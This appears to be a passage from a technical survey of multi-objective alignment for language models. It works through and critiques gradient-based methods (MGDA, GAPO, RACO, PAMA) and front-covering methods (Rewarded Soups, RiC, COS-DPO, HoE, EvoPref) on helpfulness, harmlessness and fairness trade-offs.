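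Under calibration, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. If a share $m$ of the group repays, then

$$m\,a + (1-m)\,b = m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1-m)\,b = m\,(1-a)$$

If half of one group repays, $b = 1-a$, and if a fifth of another group repays, $b = (1-a)/4$. Both equations hold only when $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which means perfect prediction. A bank therefore has to give up calibration or balance unless the groups repay at equal rates or the scores are perfect.

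A similar conflict arises with reward models, which Choi and colleagues want to be both fair and accurate about the strength of preferences. In the example with 90% and 80% agreement, the perfectly calibrated reward model had a parity gap of 0.14, so it could not meet a strict limit on the gap without becoming less accurate. The conflict arises here because people disagree more within one group than within the other, just as it arises in lending when groups repay at different rates.

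Someone has to choose which requirement to relax, because the choice cannot be derived mathematically. Parity is appropriate when unequal accuracy is itself unjust. A floor is appropriate when a group needs a certain standard of service, and a max-min rule when improving the worst result matters more than improving the average. Someone also has to decide which groups count and which attributes may affect an answer. Choi and colleagues describe an educational chatbot that may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to the student's gender, though adapting to age could be discrimination in another setting.

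*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that a general-purpose model cannot be fair in every context, because each combination of population and use has its own requirements. It adds that a system can be unfair even if each of its components passes a fairness test. The people responsible for a particular use should therefore largely choose the definition of fairness, together with the people it affects and within the law. An organisation that adapts a model to screen job applications can identify the groups at risk, justify one definition and test the finished system against it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this for uses that nobody has described yet.

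## Finding an update that improves every objective

A model well inside the Pareto front can still improve on every objective, but training with a fixed weighted sum may immediately trade one objective for another. Gradient-based methods recalculate the weights at each step to look for an update that improves every objective.

### The shortest average gradient

The gradient of a loss has one entry for each trainable weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training takes a small step against the gradient. If training moves the weights by $-\eta v$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, the loss with gradient $g_i$ falls by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot v$. The dot product $g_i \cdot v$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, because a small step against either gradient raises the other one's loss.

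Suppose a model has two trainable weights, and the gradients are $(4, 0)$ for the usefulness loss and $(-1, 1)$ for the safety loss. The gradients conflict because their dot product, −4, is negative. Their plain average is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and a step against it lowers the usefulness loss by $6\eta$ but raises the safety loss by $\eta$. The usefulness gradient dominates the average because it is nearly three times as long as the safety gradient.

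The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced, chooses the weights differently. It finds the shortest vector among all the weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k \ge 0} \Big\| \sum_i c_i\, g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i = 1$$

For two conflicting gradients, the solution is

$$c_1 = \frac{\|g_2\|^2 - g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}, \qquad c_2 = 1 - c_1$$

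In the example, $c_1 = (2 + 4)/26 \approx 0.23$ and $c_2 \approx 0.77$. The weighted average is about $(0.15, 0.77)$, and a step against it lowers both losses by $0.62\eta$.

This works in general. Let $v$ be the shortest average. If $g_i \cdot v$ were smaller than $\|v\|^2$ for some objective, shifting a little weight towards $g_i$ would make the average shorter, which is impossible. The update therefore lowers every loss by at least $\eta\|v\|^2$, and by exactly that amount for every objective with a positive weight.

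This guarantee holds only for very small steps computed from exact gradients. In practice, developers estimate gradients from batches of examples and usually pass the result to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, so the final update can still make one objective worse.

### Where the algorithm stops

MGDA stops when the shortest average is zero. It has then reached a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step improves every objective. Every model on the Pareto front is Pareto-stationary, but so are some models well short of it.

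Pareto stationarity doesn't guarantee a good trade-off, even at a point on the Pareto front. Take a model with a single trainable weight $\theta$, a usefulness loss of $\theta^2$ and a safety loss of $(\theta - 1)^2$. Between 0 and 1, one loss falls as the other rises, so every value in that range is Pareto-stationary. If MGDA starts at −1, it moves to 0 and stops there, with a usefulness loss of 0 and a safety loss of 1. If it starts at 2, it stops at 1, with the losses reversed. If it starts at 0.9, it doesn't move. Minimising the equally weighted sum leads to 0.5 from any starting point.

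The result therefore depends on where training begins. A developer who starts with an overly cautious model may end up with one too, because the algorithm makes no update that would reduce safety, even to increase usefulness. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) points out that MGDA can stop wherever two gradients point in opposite directions, even if neither loss, nor their sum, is near its minimum.

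### Why small gradients get large weights

MGDA also tends to favour objectives with small gradients. In the two-weight example, the shorter gradient received 77% of the weight. Suppose the safety objective is nearly satisfied, so that its gradient shrinks to a tenth, $(-0.1, 0.1)$. MGDA now gives it 97.5% of the weight, and each loss falls by only $0.0095\eta$, about one sixty-fifth as much as before. Usefulness still has a large gradient, but it improves slowly because safety is nearly satisfied.

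Vári-Kakas and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two invented losses that share a single best point. One loss has a steep, curved valley. MGDA reached the valley floor and stalled because the gradient of that loss had almost vanished there. Equal weights reached the shared best point in 1,201 steps. A version of MGDA that scales every gradient to the same length needed 319 steps, and their method, MGDA-Decoupled, needed 265. Because the two losses have the same best point, this example tests speed and gives little evidence about real trade-offs.

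### Rescaling or correcting the step

*GAPO* (gradient-adaptive policy optimisation) divides each gradient by a power of its length before looking for the shortest average:

$$\tilde{g}_i = \frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^{p}}$$

It then steps against the average of the rescaled gradients. With $p = 1$, every rescaled gradient has length 1. The step still improves every objective, but the improvements are proportional to the lengths of the original gradients, so objectives further from their optimum tend to improve faster. With $p = 2$, the improvements are proportional to the squared lengths.

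With two objectives and $p = 1$, the shortest average always gives each rescaled gradient a weight of one half, so GAPO doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem. It just adds two gradients of equal length. This resembles the reward normalisation in MO-GRPO, but equalises gradients instead of rewards. P-GAPO, the variant for mapping the Pareto front, replaces the halves with weights chosen by the user, so it no longer guarantees that every objective improves.

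*MGDA-Decoupled* divides each gradient by its loss to calculate the weights, but applies those weights to the original gradients:

$$\min_{c} \Big\| \sum_i c_i\, \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \Big\|, \qquad v = \sum_i c_i\, g_i$$

A gradient that is small relative to its loss suggests that the objective is still far from its minimum, so that objective gets more weight. This assumes that the lowest possible loss is near zero. A DPO loss can't get that low when annotators disagree, so an objective with noisy labels may always look far from its minimum, even when it isn't.

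*RACO* (reward-free alignment for conflicting objectives) starts from the user's weights $w_i$ and the weighted gradient $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$. It builds on an earlier method called conflict-averse gradient descent, which looks near $g_0$ for the direction that most helps whichever objective is doing worst. This search produces correction weights $p_i$. RACO caps each one at the user's weight for that objective and then takes the step

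$$v = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\, \frac{\tilde{G}}{\|\tilde{G}\|}, \qquad \tilde{G} = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 for usefulness and 0.2 for safety, and the correction weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The cap reduces the second correction weight to 0.2, so safety's share of the correction falls from 60% to a third. Without the cap, the correction could override the user's preference for usefulness.

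The table compares these methods on the two example gradients, with equal user weights for RACO. The numbers are multiples of $\eta$, and a negative number means the loss rises. The methods take steps of different lengths, so the signs and the balance within each row are more informative than the sizes.

| Method | Fall in usefulness loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.00 | −1.00 |
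| MGDA | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| MGDA-Decoupled, with losses of 2 and 0.5 | 8.00 | −1.60 |
| RACO, $c = 0.4$ | 4.21 | −0.11 |
| RACO, $c = 0.5$ | 3.76 | 0.12 |

In this case MGDA-Decoupled makes safety worse, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe the MGDA variants as finding a direction that improves all objectives. Dividing by the losses raises the weight on usefulness to 0.6, and the original usefulness gradient then outweighs the safety gradient. The problem is smaller at the start of DPO training, when every loss equals $\log 2$ and MGDA-Decoupled chooses the same weights as plain MGDA. RACO reduces the harm to safety but removes it only if $c$ is large enough, here about 0.45.

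### A cheaper calculation for reinforcement learning

MGDA needs a separate gradient for every objective, and each gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters. GAPO saves memory by calculating the weight of each objective from the last layer's gradients alone, so the guarantee of joint improvement covers only that layer. Training only an adapter would also shrink the gradients.

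He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid comparing gradients altogether with a method called PAMA. It relies on a feature of PPO. Each objective assigns a generated response an advantage, which measures how much better the response turned out than expected. For a given response, the objectives' gradients all point along the same line and differ only in their advantages. The search for the shortest vector can therefore become a search for the smallest weighted average of a few numbers:

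$$\min_{c} \Big( \sum_i c_i A_i \Big)^2$$

PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, then uses the smallest advantage as the training signal. A response with advantages of 3 for usefulness and 1 for safety gets a signal of 1. If its safety advantage were −1, the signal would be 0, whereas a plain average of the original advantages would be 1 and would encourage the less safe response.

This rule can be too strict. In the A/B/C example, suppose the model gives the three responses equally often, so usefulness and safety both average about 4.7. A beats the average only on usefulness, C beats it only on safety, and B beats it on neither. If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, it reinforces none of them and training stops. But replacing B with equal amounts of A and C would raise both averages to 5, so the policy is not Pareto-stationary. He and Maghsudi present a proof that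 PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point. Their derivation leaves out the average over responses and treats this as a harmless simplification, but the example shows that it can stop training before the policy reaches such a point.

The researchers compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum and with MGDA-UB, an approximation of MGDA. With GPT-2 (125 million parameters), PAMA scored highest on both positive sentiment and length in film reviews. They repeated that test eight times. In the largest test, they trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on LLaMA-2-7B, once for each method, with rewards for harmlessness and length.

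| Method | Harmlessness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

He and Maghsudi say that PAMA optimises both rewards effectively here, but it has the best harmlessness score and the worst length score. None of the three models dominates another, so they represent three different trade-offs. Length is also a poor stand-in for usefulness.

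The need for a method that takes less computation is also in dispute. He and Maghsudi estimate that comparing 10 gradients of 10 billion entries each takes about $10^{12}$ operations, which they call infeasible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per weight for each token, so $10^{12}$ operations is roughly what it takes to train a model of that size on 17 tokens. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the extra calculation negligible with four objectives. Storing the gradients and computing them separately are more serious burdens.

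### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* tested GAPO by training Mistral-7B with PPO, using Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models. The listed settings don't include an adapter. The same reward and cost models then scored the responses to about 8,200 test prompts, with the sign of the cost reversed so that higher is better.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Responses scored harmless |
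|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO for helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO for harmlessness | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Adaptive reward weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

Both versions of GAPO dominated MGDA, and most of the gain was in harmlessness. They also dominated Safe RLHF, but that run seems to have been a weak baseline. The starting model already met the safety limit, so the constraint gave little reason to make it safer, and training should have used the room under the limit to increase helpfulness. The final model still had room under the limit, but its helpfulness was only 5.02, far below the 9.52 that PPO reached without a limit, so the run had probably not converged.

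GPT-4o also judged the models on 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts for harmlessness. It rated GAPO with $p = 1$ about as highly on each objective as the model trained for that objective alone. It preferred $p = 1$ to $p = 2$ by a wide margin, although the reward models had scored the two similarly.

The main comparison doesn't include a fixed, equally weighted sum of the rewards, but a second test compared P-GAPO with weighted sums at helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO generally did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sums did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The description of GAPO is inconsistent. In the main text, the update adds the rescaled gradients, but in the appendix it applies the weights to the original losses. Taken literally, the appendix version would turn the two-objective method with $p = 1$ into an equally weighted sum.

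*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on BeaverTails preference pairs. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, then compared RACO's responses with those of models trained on a weighted sum of DPO losses. The table shows RACO's win rates.

| Starting model | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
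| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 63.9% | 50.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 57.8% | 64.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemma3-4B, instruction-tuned | 47.6% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma3-4B, base | 57.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |

RACO won more than half the time in 10 of the 12 settings, with an average win rate of 57%. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half a win. With so few prompts, chance could move a win rate by about 11 points up or down, so only three of the 12 win rates are clearly above 50%. RACO also had an extra parameter to tune, the correction size $c$, which a search set between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the model.

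RACO did better in a test on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and brevity. With 80% of the weight on quality, only RACO also strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's preference for shorter summaries. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was longer. For such a pair, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so no step can improve both objectives. RACO's gains on both must therefore come from the other pairs, in which the better summary was shorter.

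### Small gains over equal weights

MGDA-Decoupled has the cleanest comparison with equal weighting of the objectives, although none of its objectives was safety or fairness. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each rated separately for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They used DPO to fine-tune all the parameters of Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B. GPT-4o then compared each model's responses with the dataset's highest-rated response to the same prompt.

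For Gemma, the win rate for instruction following was 51.8% with MGDA-Decoupled, 51.4% with equal weights and 51.0% before training. MGDA-Decoupled had a higher net win rate (wins minus losses) than equal weights on all four objectives, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. On overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled raised the net win rate by 2.3 points over the starting model, and it was the only method whose improvement was statistically significant.

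Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested each method only against the starting model, so one method can differ significantly from that model while another does not, even if the two methods don't differ significantly from each other. For Qwen, every method improved significantly. MGDA-Decoupled had the largest overall gain, at 4.7 points, but the version with equal-length gradients gained 4.1 points and did better on three of the four objectives.

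They argue that MGDA-Decoupled gets closer to the Pareto front than equal weights do, because it scored higher on every objective with both models. This consistency is some evidence for their claim, but the four scores overlap heavily, since an honest response is often a truthful one. The overlap may also explain why the gains were small, because the method has little to fix when gradients rarely conflict. The KL penalty has a similar effect, as it pulls every objective towards the same reference model. Their language-model tests left out plain MGDA, so the results can't show whether dividing by the loss helped.

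### Whether well-tuned weights do as well

Researchers had already debated whether gradient-based methods outperform weighted sums in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks. Many papers reported that they did, but two studies in 2022 attributed much of the advantage to poorly tuned baselines.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained small translation models from English into two languages at once. For each language pair, they traced the Pareto front of weighted sums with 54 models, covering nine mixtures of the two tasks at six learning rates each. MGDA and the other gradient-based methods produced models on that front but not beyond it. In most runs, the task weights set by these methods barely changed during training, so the methods worked much like training with fixed weights. When one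 of the languages was Romanian, which had little training data, only weighted sums produced the best models for both languages.

Xin and colleagues also showed how one method can falsely appear better than another. Trying only three learning rates, as many papers do, added six to seven times as much variation to the results as changing the random seed. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 labels, published error rates for MGDA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. When Xin and colleagues ran their own test, the error rate was 9.53% for MGDA and 9.23% for the weighted sum.

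Kurin and colleagues went further and used equal weights throughout. With standard techniques against overfitting, equal weights matched the gradient-based methods on three image benchmarks and on simulated robot tasks trained with reinforcement learning. A run with 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with MGDA. Kurin and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods had looked better partly because those methods stop early or add noise, which reduces overfitting. They also note that the 2018 code that popularised MGDA for neural networks already rescaled each gradient using its length and its loss, so the recent remedies have a precedent.

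The two studies reach different conclusions about whether equal weights are enough. Xin and colleagues found that the choice of weights mattered a lot on a benchmark of street scenes, where one task's loss was ten times the other's. Choosing the weights carefully is safer for language models, because scores from different reward models have no common scale and neither study gives a reason to expect equal weights to balance them.

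Defenders of gradient-based methods reply that weighted sums cannot reach every good trade-off. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* cites a 2023 theoretical paper, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, for the claim that weighted sums are inherently limited in finding balanced solutions. This limitation, the problem of dents in the front, is a good reason to expect gradient-based methods to do better in some cases, but it does not apply equally to every method. RACO's convergence theorem shows that training ends at a stationary point of the user's weighted loss, where ordinary training on that loss could also stop. Any advantage for RACO must therefore come from reaching a better stationary point or reaching one sooner.

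The results from translation might not hold for reinforcement learning on language models. The policy generates its own training examples, so if early training steps sacrifice safety, it may stop producing the safe and useful responses it needs to learn from. Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question, and Kurin and colleagues tested it only on robots.

The tests on language models don't settle the question, because they included far fewer baselines. GAPO's comparison used four sets of weights and RACO's used five, while Vári-Kakas and colleagues used only equal weights. When the KL penalty is weak, a good balance may lie between two tested settings. GAPO's lead at the middle weights could therefore reflect either a real advantage or a coarse search.

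The extra computation that MGDA needs could be used in other ways. In experiments by Xin and colleagues, calculating separate gradients cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, trained slightly faster than the small one with MGDA and improved results on both translation tasks. A developer fine-tuning an existing model can't make it deeper, but could use the time to try more weightings of the objectives.

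## Covering the whole range of trade-offs with one model or a few

A weighted sum, a constraint or a gradient-based method usually produces a model with one fixed balance between its objectives. Different products need different balances, and users of the same product may too. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue that fixing the trade-off before training means that engineers decide it for everyone and makes the decision less transparent. They propose covering the whole Pareto front and choosing a trade-off from it after training.

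The most direct way to cover the range of trade-offs is to train a separate model for each set of weights, but the number of models grows quickly. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 models and three require 66. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, report that one reinforcement learning run on Llama-2-7B took about 42 hours on four GPUs. At that rate, 66 runs in a row would take nearly four months. Wider steps would save time but could miss good trade-offs.

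### Averaging specialised models

Rewarded Soups, the method that Rame and colleagues introduced, trains one model per objective from a shared starting point and then averages their parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$$

The coefficients $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For three objectives, the developer does 3 training runs instead of 66, and only has to compute a new average for each new trade-off. The developer can set the coefficients equal to the preference weights, or try several values and keep the best.

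The method works only if an assumption called linear mode connectivity holds. For every objective $k$, the averaged model must score at least as well as the average of the specialists' scores:

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

Under the first assumption, if one specialist averages 10 for usefulness and 0 for safety, and the other averages 0 and 10, the model halfway between them averages at least 5 on both. Rame and colleagues also make the stronger assumption that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. They prove that both assumptions hold approximately in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, which is reasonable while the specialists stay close to their shared starting point. The first assumption fails for networks trained from scratch.

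Their language experiments used PPO to train LoRA adapters on LLaMA-7B. On two summarisation tasks, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy, the averaged models traced nearly the same front as separate models trained on weighted sums. For several other tasks, both reward models scored whether answers were adequate. None of the experiments included a safety reward. Specialists trained on such similar rewards are unlikely to differ much, so these tests provide little evidence about averaging a helpfulness specialist with a harmlessness specialist.

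Ghari and colleagues warn that when objectives conflict, the specialists can diverge so much that the merged model does poorly on every objective. Their method, IterativeRS, merges the specialists every $m$ steps and restarts each one from the merged model. Merging after every step is equivalent to training on the weighted sum of the objectives, and merging once at the end gives Rewarded Soups. Their analysis suggests that an intermediate $m$ may work best, although it assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

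One test of IterativeRS involved fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for 160 steps, merging the models every 40. IterativeRS had an average score of 0.485, compared with 0.473 for Rewarded Soups and 0.453 for a combined reward. The other tests concerned molecules and DNA sequences, so the method remains untested on safety and fairness. The preference weights affect every merge, so IterativeRS needs another training run for each new trade-off. Avoiding that retraining is the main advantage of Rewarded Soups.

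### Giving one model the preferences as an input

Another approach trains a single model that takes the desired trade-off as part of its input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) writes the trade-off into the prompt as a list of target scores. The method, RiC, scores existing responses with every reward model and rescales each reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then adds each response's scores to its prompt and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model to produce that response. The data include poor responses as well as good ones, so the model learns what responses with each combination of scores look like. When the model is in use, the prompt contains the scores the user wants.

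Few responses in the original data score well on every objective, so a second stage generates more of them. The model receives the maximum target for every objective but one, which gets a random target. The reward models score the new responses, and training continues on those that pass a threshold on at least one objective.

RiC also needs a rule for turning preference weights into target scores. With $N$ objectives, where the scores for objective $i$ range from $r_i^{\min}$ to $r_i^{\max}$, Yang and colleagues use

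$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \ge 1/N \\ r_i^{\min} + N w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}) & \text{if } w_i < 1/N \end{cases}$$

Suppose usefulness and safety scores both range from −2 to 2, and a user gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The usefulness target is then 2, and the safety target is 0.4, which is 60% of the way up the range. With equal weights, both targets are 2. The training data may contain no response that scores 2 on both, in which case the model has to extrapolate.

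In RiC, a safety weight of 0 sets the safety target to −2, which prompts the model for a response like the least safe ones in the training data. A zero weight in a weighted sum only removes safety from the training objective.

COS-DPO gives the model the weights themselves. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, draw random weights $w$ at each training step, give them to the model, and use the same weights to combine the DPO losses:

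$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{L}_i\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x, w)\big)\Big]$$

A language model takes tokens as input, not a list of weights. Two small networks therefore convert the weights into a mask over eight trainable vectors, which the model processes before the prompt. In the language experiments, Ren and colleagues trained the networks, the vectors and rank-4 LoRA adapters together.

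COS-DPO also lets a developer change the strength of the KL penalty after training. From the formula for the best policy, multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ gives

$$\log \pi_{c\beta} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{c}\log \pi_{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

Doubling the penalty means averaging the log-probabilities of the reference model and the trained model. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this on search ranking. In a language model, the formula applies to whole responses, so applying it token by token would be an approximation.

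Panacea trains only a low-rank adapter and puts the preference weights inside it, where they scale some of the adapter's directions. The same trained matrices therefore change the model differently for each set of preference weights.

Multi-Objective Control (MOC) uses reinforcement learning to train one policy that takes the preferences as input. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model this way on a single A6000 GPU, which has 48 gigabytes of memory. Training all 7 billion weights with the Adam optimiser normally takes about 56 gigabytes for its running averages alone, so they probably trained an adapter or saved memory in another way. They report that MOC followed preferences more closely than the methods they compared it with and generalised to preferences not used in training.

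### Routing among adapters

Li and colleagues introduced HoE (hierarchical mixture-of-experts), which combines several adapters inside one model. HoE starts with a separate model fine-tuned for each objective, subtracts the original weights to find what fine-tuning changed, and compresses each change into a low-rank adapter. To cover the middle of the front, it also merges the changes for different objectives into an adapter for a mixed preference, such as equal weights on two objectives.

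Small networks called routers decide how much each adapter contributes. If $x$ is the input to a layer with original weights $W$, the output is

$$Wx + \sum_j c_j(x)\, B_j A_j x$$

where the contributions $c_j(x)$ depend on the input and can change from one token to the next. In one example, a user asked what to say to a friend whose heavy makeup made her look like a clown. The helpfulness adapter contributed most to the opening of the reply, and the harmlessness and humour adapters contributed more to the suggested compliment that followed.

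Li and colleagues train each router for one set of preference weights, with the adapters frozen. They use Chebyshev scalarisation because training on a weighted sum tended to drift towards the ends of the front. When a user's preference falls between the learned ones, HoE mixes the settings for the nearest ones. For example, a user who wants weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an equal mixture of the settings for (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3).

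HoE can skip training the specialists only if suitable ones already exist, and its routers still need training, so Li and colleagues' claim that it eliminates the need to train any models is too broad. In their estimate for three objectives, training the routers took about 6 hours. Training three specialists from scratch would add 126 hours, the same as for Rewarded Soups. HoE also took about 1.2 times as long as a single model to generate a response.

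### Evolving a population of adapters

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) searches for a Pareto front without calculating gradients. It starts with 32 rank-16 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct. In each of 50 generations, the model answers the same 256 prompts with each adapter. A reward model scores helpfulness, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 scores harmlessness. The honesty score is accuracy on 100 TruthfulQA questions.

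Selection favours adapters that few or no others dominate. Among equally ranked adapters, it favours those with scores unlike the rest, which prevents the population from settling on one trade-off. New adapters come from adding random noise to the survivors and sometimes mixing two of them. An archive divides the possible scores into a grid of 1,000 cells and keeps at most one adapter per cell. At the end of a run, the archive held 187 adapters on average.

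Mixing two adapters is less simple than it looks. To keep the rank at 16, Guo and colleagues average the two thin matrices separately. With equal mixing, the result is

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

Neither parent contains the last two products. Selection can discard mixtures that work badly. Removing this step made the final front slightly worse, so it seems to help the search. A developer who averaged LoRA matrices this way for Rewarded Soups would have no selection step.

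### Hypervolume

The usual score for a whole front is its hypervolume. With two objectives, the developer chooses a reference point, normally one that is worse than every model on both. Each model defines a rectangle, with one corner at the reference point and the opposite corner at the model's scores. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes, and the hypervolume is the total volume they cover.

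For example, a front might consist of responses A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10), with (0, 0) as the reference point. The hypervolume is 16, the area of B's 4-by-4 rectangle. A and C are also on the front, but they add nothing because each is no better than the reference point on one objective. A's rectangle, for instance, is 10 wide and 0 high, so it has no area.

Moving the reference point changes this:

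| Reference point | A, B and C | A and C only | B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | 37 | 21 | 25 |
| (−2, −2) | 60 | 44 | 36 |

With a reference point of (0, 0) or (−1, −1), B alone has a larger hypervolume than A and C together, but with (−2, −2) it has a smaller one. This is because a more distant reference point gives more weight to the extremes of a front relative to its middle. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when they use the same reference point. Changing the units of one objective doesn't affect how fronts rank if the reference point is converted too, because every hypervolume is multiplied by the same factor.

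The hypervolume also depends on whether the points are single responses or whole policies. Policies that mix A and C can reach every point on the straight line between them. The area under that line is 50, so the front of policies has about three times the hypervolume of the three responses.

Errors in the reward models tend to inflate the hypervolume. Suppose the set also includes the vaguer answer from the background section, which scores 3 for usefulness and 4 for safety. B dominates it, so it adds nothing to the hypervolume. If the safety model mistakenly gave it a 6, the hypervolume would rise from 16 to 22, but underrating it by the same amount would change nothing. Adding a model can never lower the hypervolume, so a method that produces hundreds of candidates has more chances to benefit from such errors than one that produces 11.

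Some papers measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. In summarisation tests by Rame and colleagues, Rewarded Soups scored 0.367 on news articles, slightly worse than the 0.340 for models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards. On Reddit posts it scored 1.176, slightly better than their 1.186.

### Comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness

Ren and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Alpaca-7B on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared COS-DPO with separate DPO runs on weighted sums and with DPO Soup, a version of Rewarded Soups that uses DPO. Each method produced 11 points.

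| Training | Hypervolume, GPT-2 | Hypervolume, Alpaca-7B | Training time, Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weighted sums | 0.177 | 0.1687 | 26.2 hours |
| DPO Soup | 0.184 | 0.1427 | 4.8 hours |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.1689 | 2.4 hours |

On Alpaca-7B, COS-DPO matched the separate runs in less than a tenth of the time. But the hypervolumes were computed from DPO losses on test pairs, where lower is better, with a reference point of (1.1, 1.1). Before any training, a DPO loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the untrained model alone would have a hypervolume of $(1.1 - 0.69)^2$, or about 0.166. The fronts from COS-DPO and the separate runs barely exceed this, and the front from DPO Soup falls below it. DPO Soup's low score is evidence that averaging can fail when objectives conflict, but the near-tie between the other two methods may only mean that neither learned much. The losses also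 don't show whether the models' own responses became more helpful or safer.

When Yang and colleagues scored generated responses, RiC produced a better front for helpfulness and harmlessness than either Rewarded Soups or reinforcement learning on weighted sums, and it used about 10% of the GPU hours that the reinforcement learning did. In theory, a model that covers every trade-off cannot beat one trained perfectly for a single set of weights when both are scored on those weights, so Li and colleagues treat reinforcement learning on weighted sums as an upper limit. RiC's better results therefore suggest that the reinforcement learning runs fell short of the best possible result.

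In their own tests on Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that HoE's front dominated Rewarded Soups' front on every pair of objectives. It also beat RiC's on five of seven pairs, but RiC did slightly better at some settings for helpfulness and harmlessness.

HoE's weakness on this pair was clearer in a second test, which used Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from two datasets that none of the methods had trained on. The table shows the combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness. PAD and PARM use additional models to steer generation.

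| Method | Psoups | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| RiC | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| HoE | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| PARM | 1.21 | 0.95 |
| PAD | 1.25 | 0.95 |

HoE ranked first in 11 of the 14 comparisons in this test, including those for helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone. Li and colleagues say PAD slightly outperformed it in the other three. But on HelpSteer2, all seven rival methods had a higher combined score for helpfulness and harmlessness, and HoE barely improved on the starting model. One likely reason is that this version of HoE had an adapter for an equal mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, but none for helpfulness and harmlessness without humour. Adding routers, one of them weighted towards these two objectives, raised the scores only to 1.05 and 0.69.

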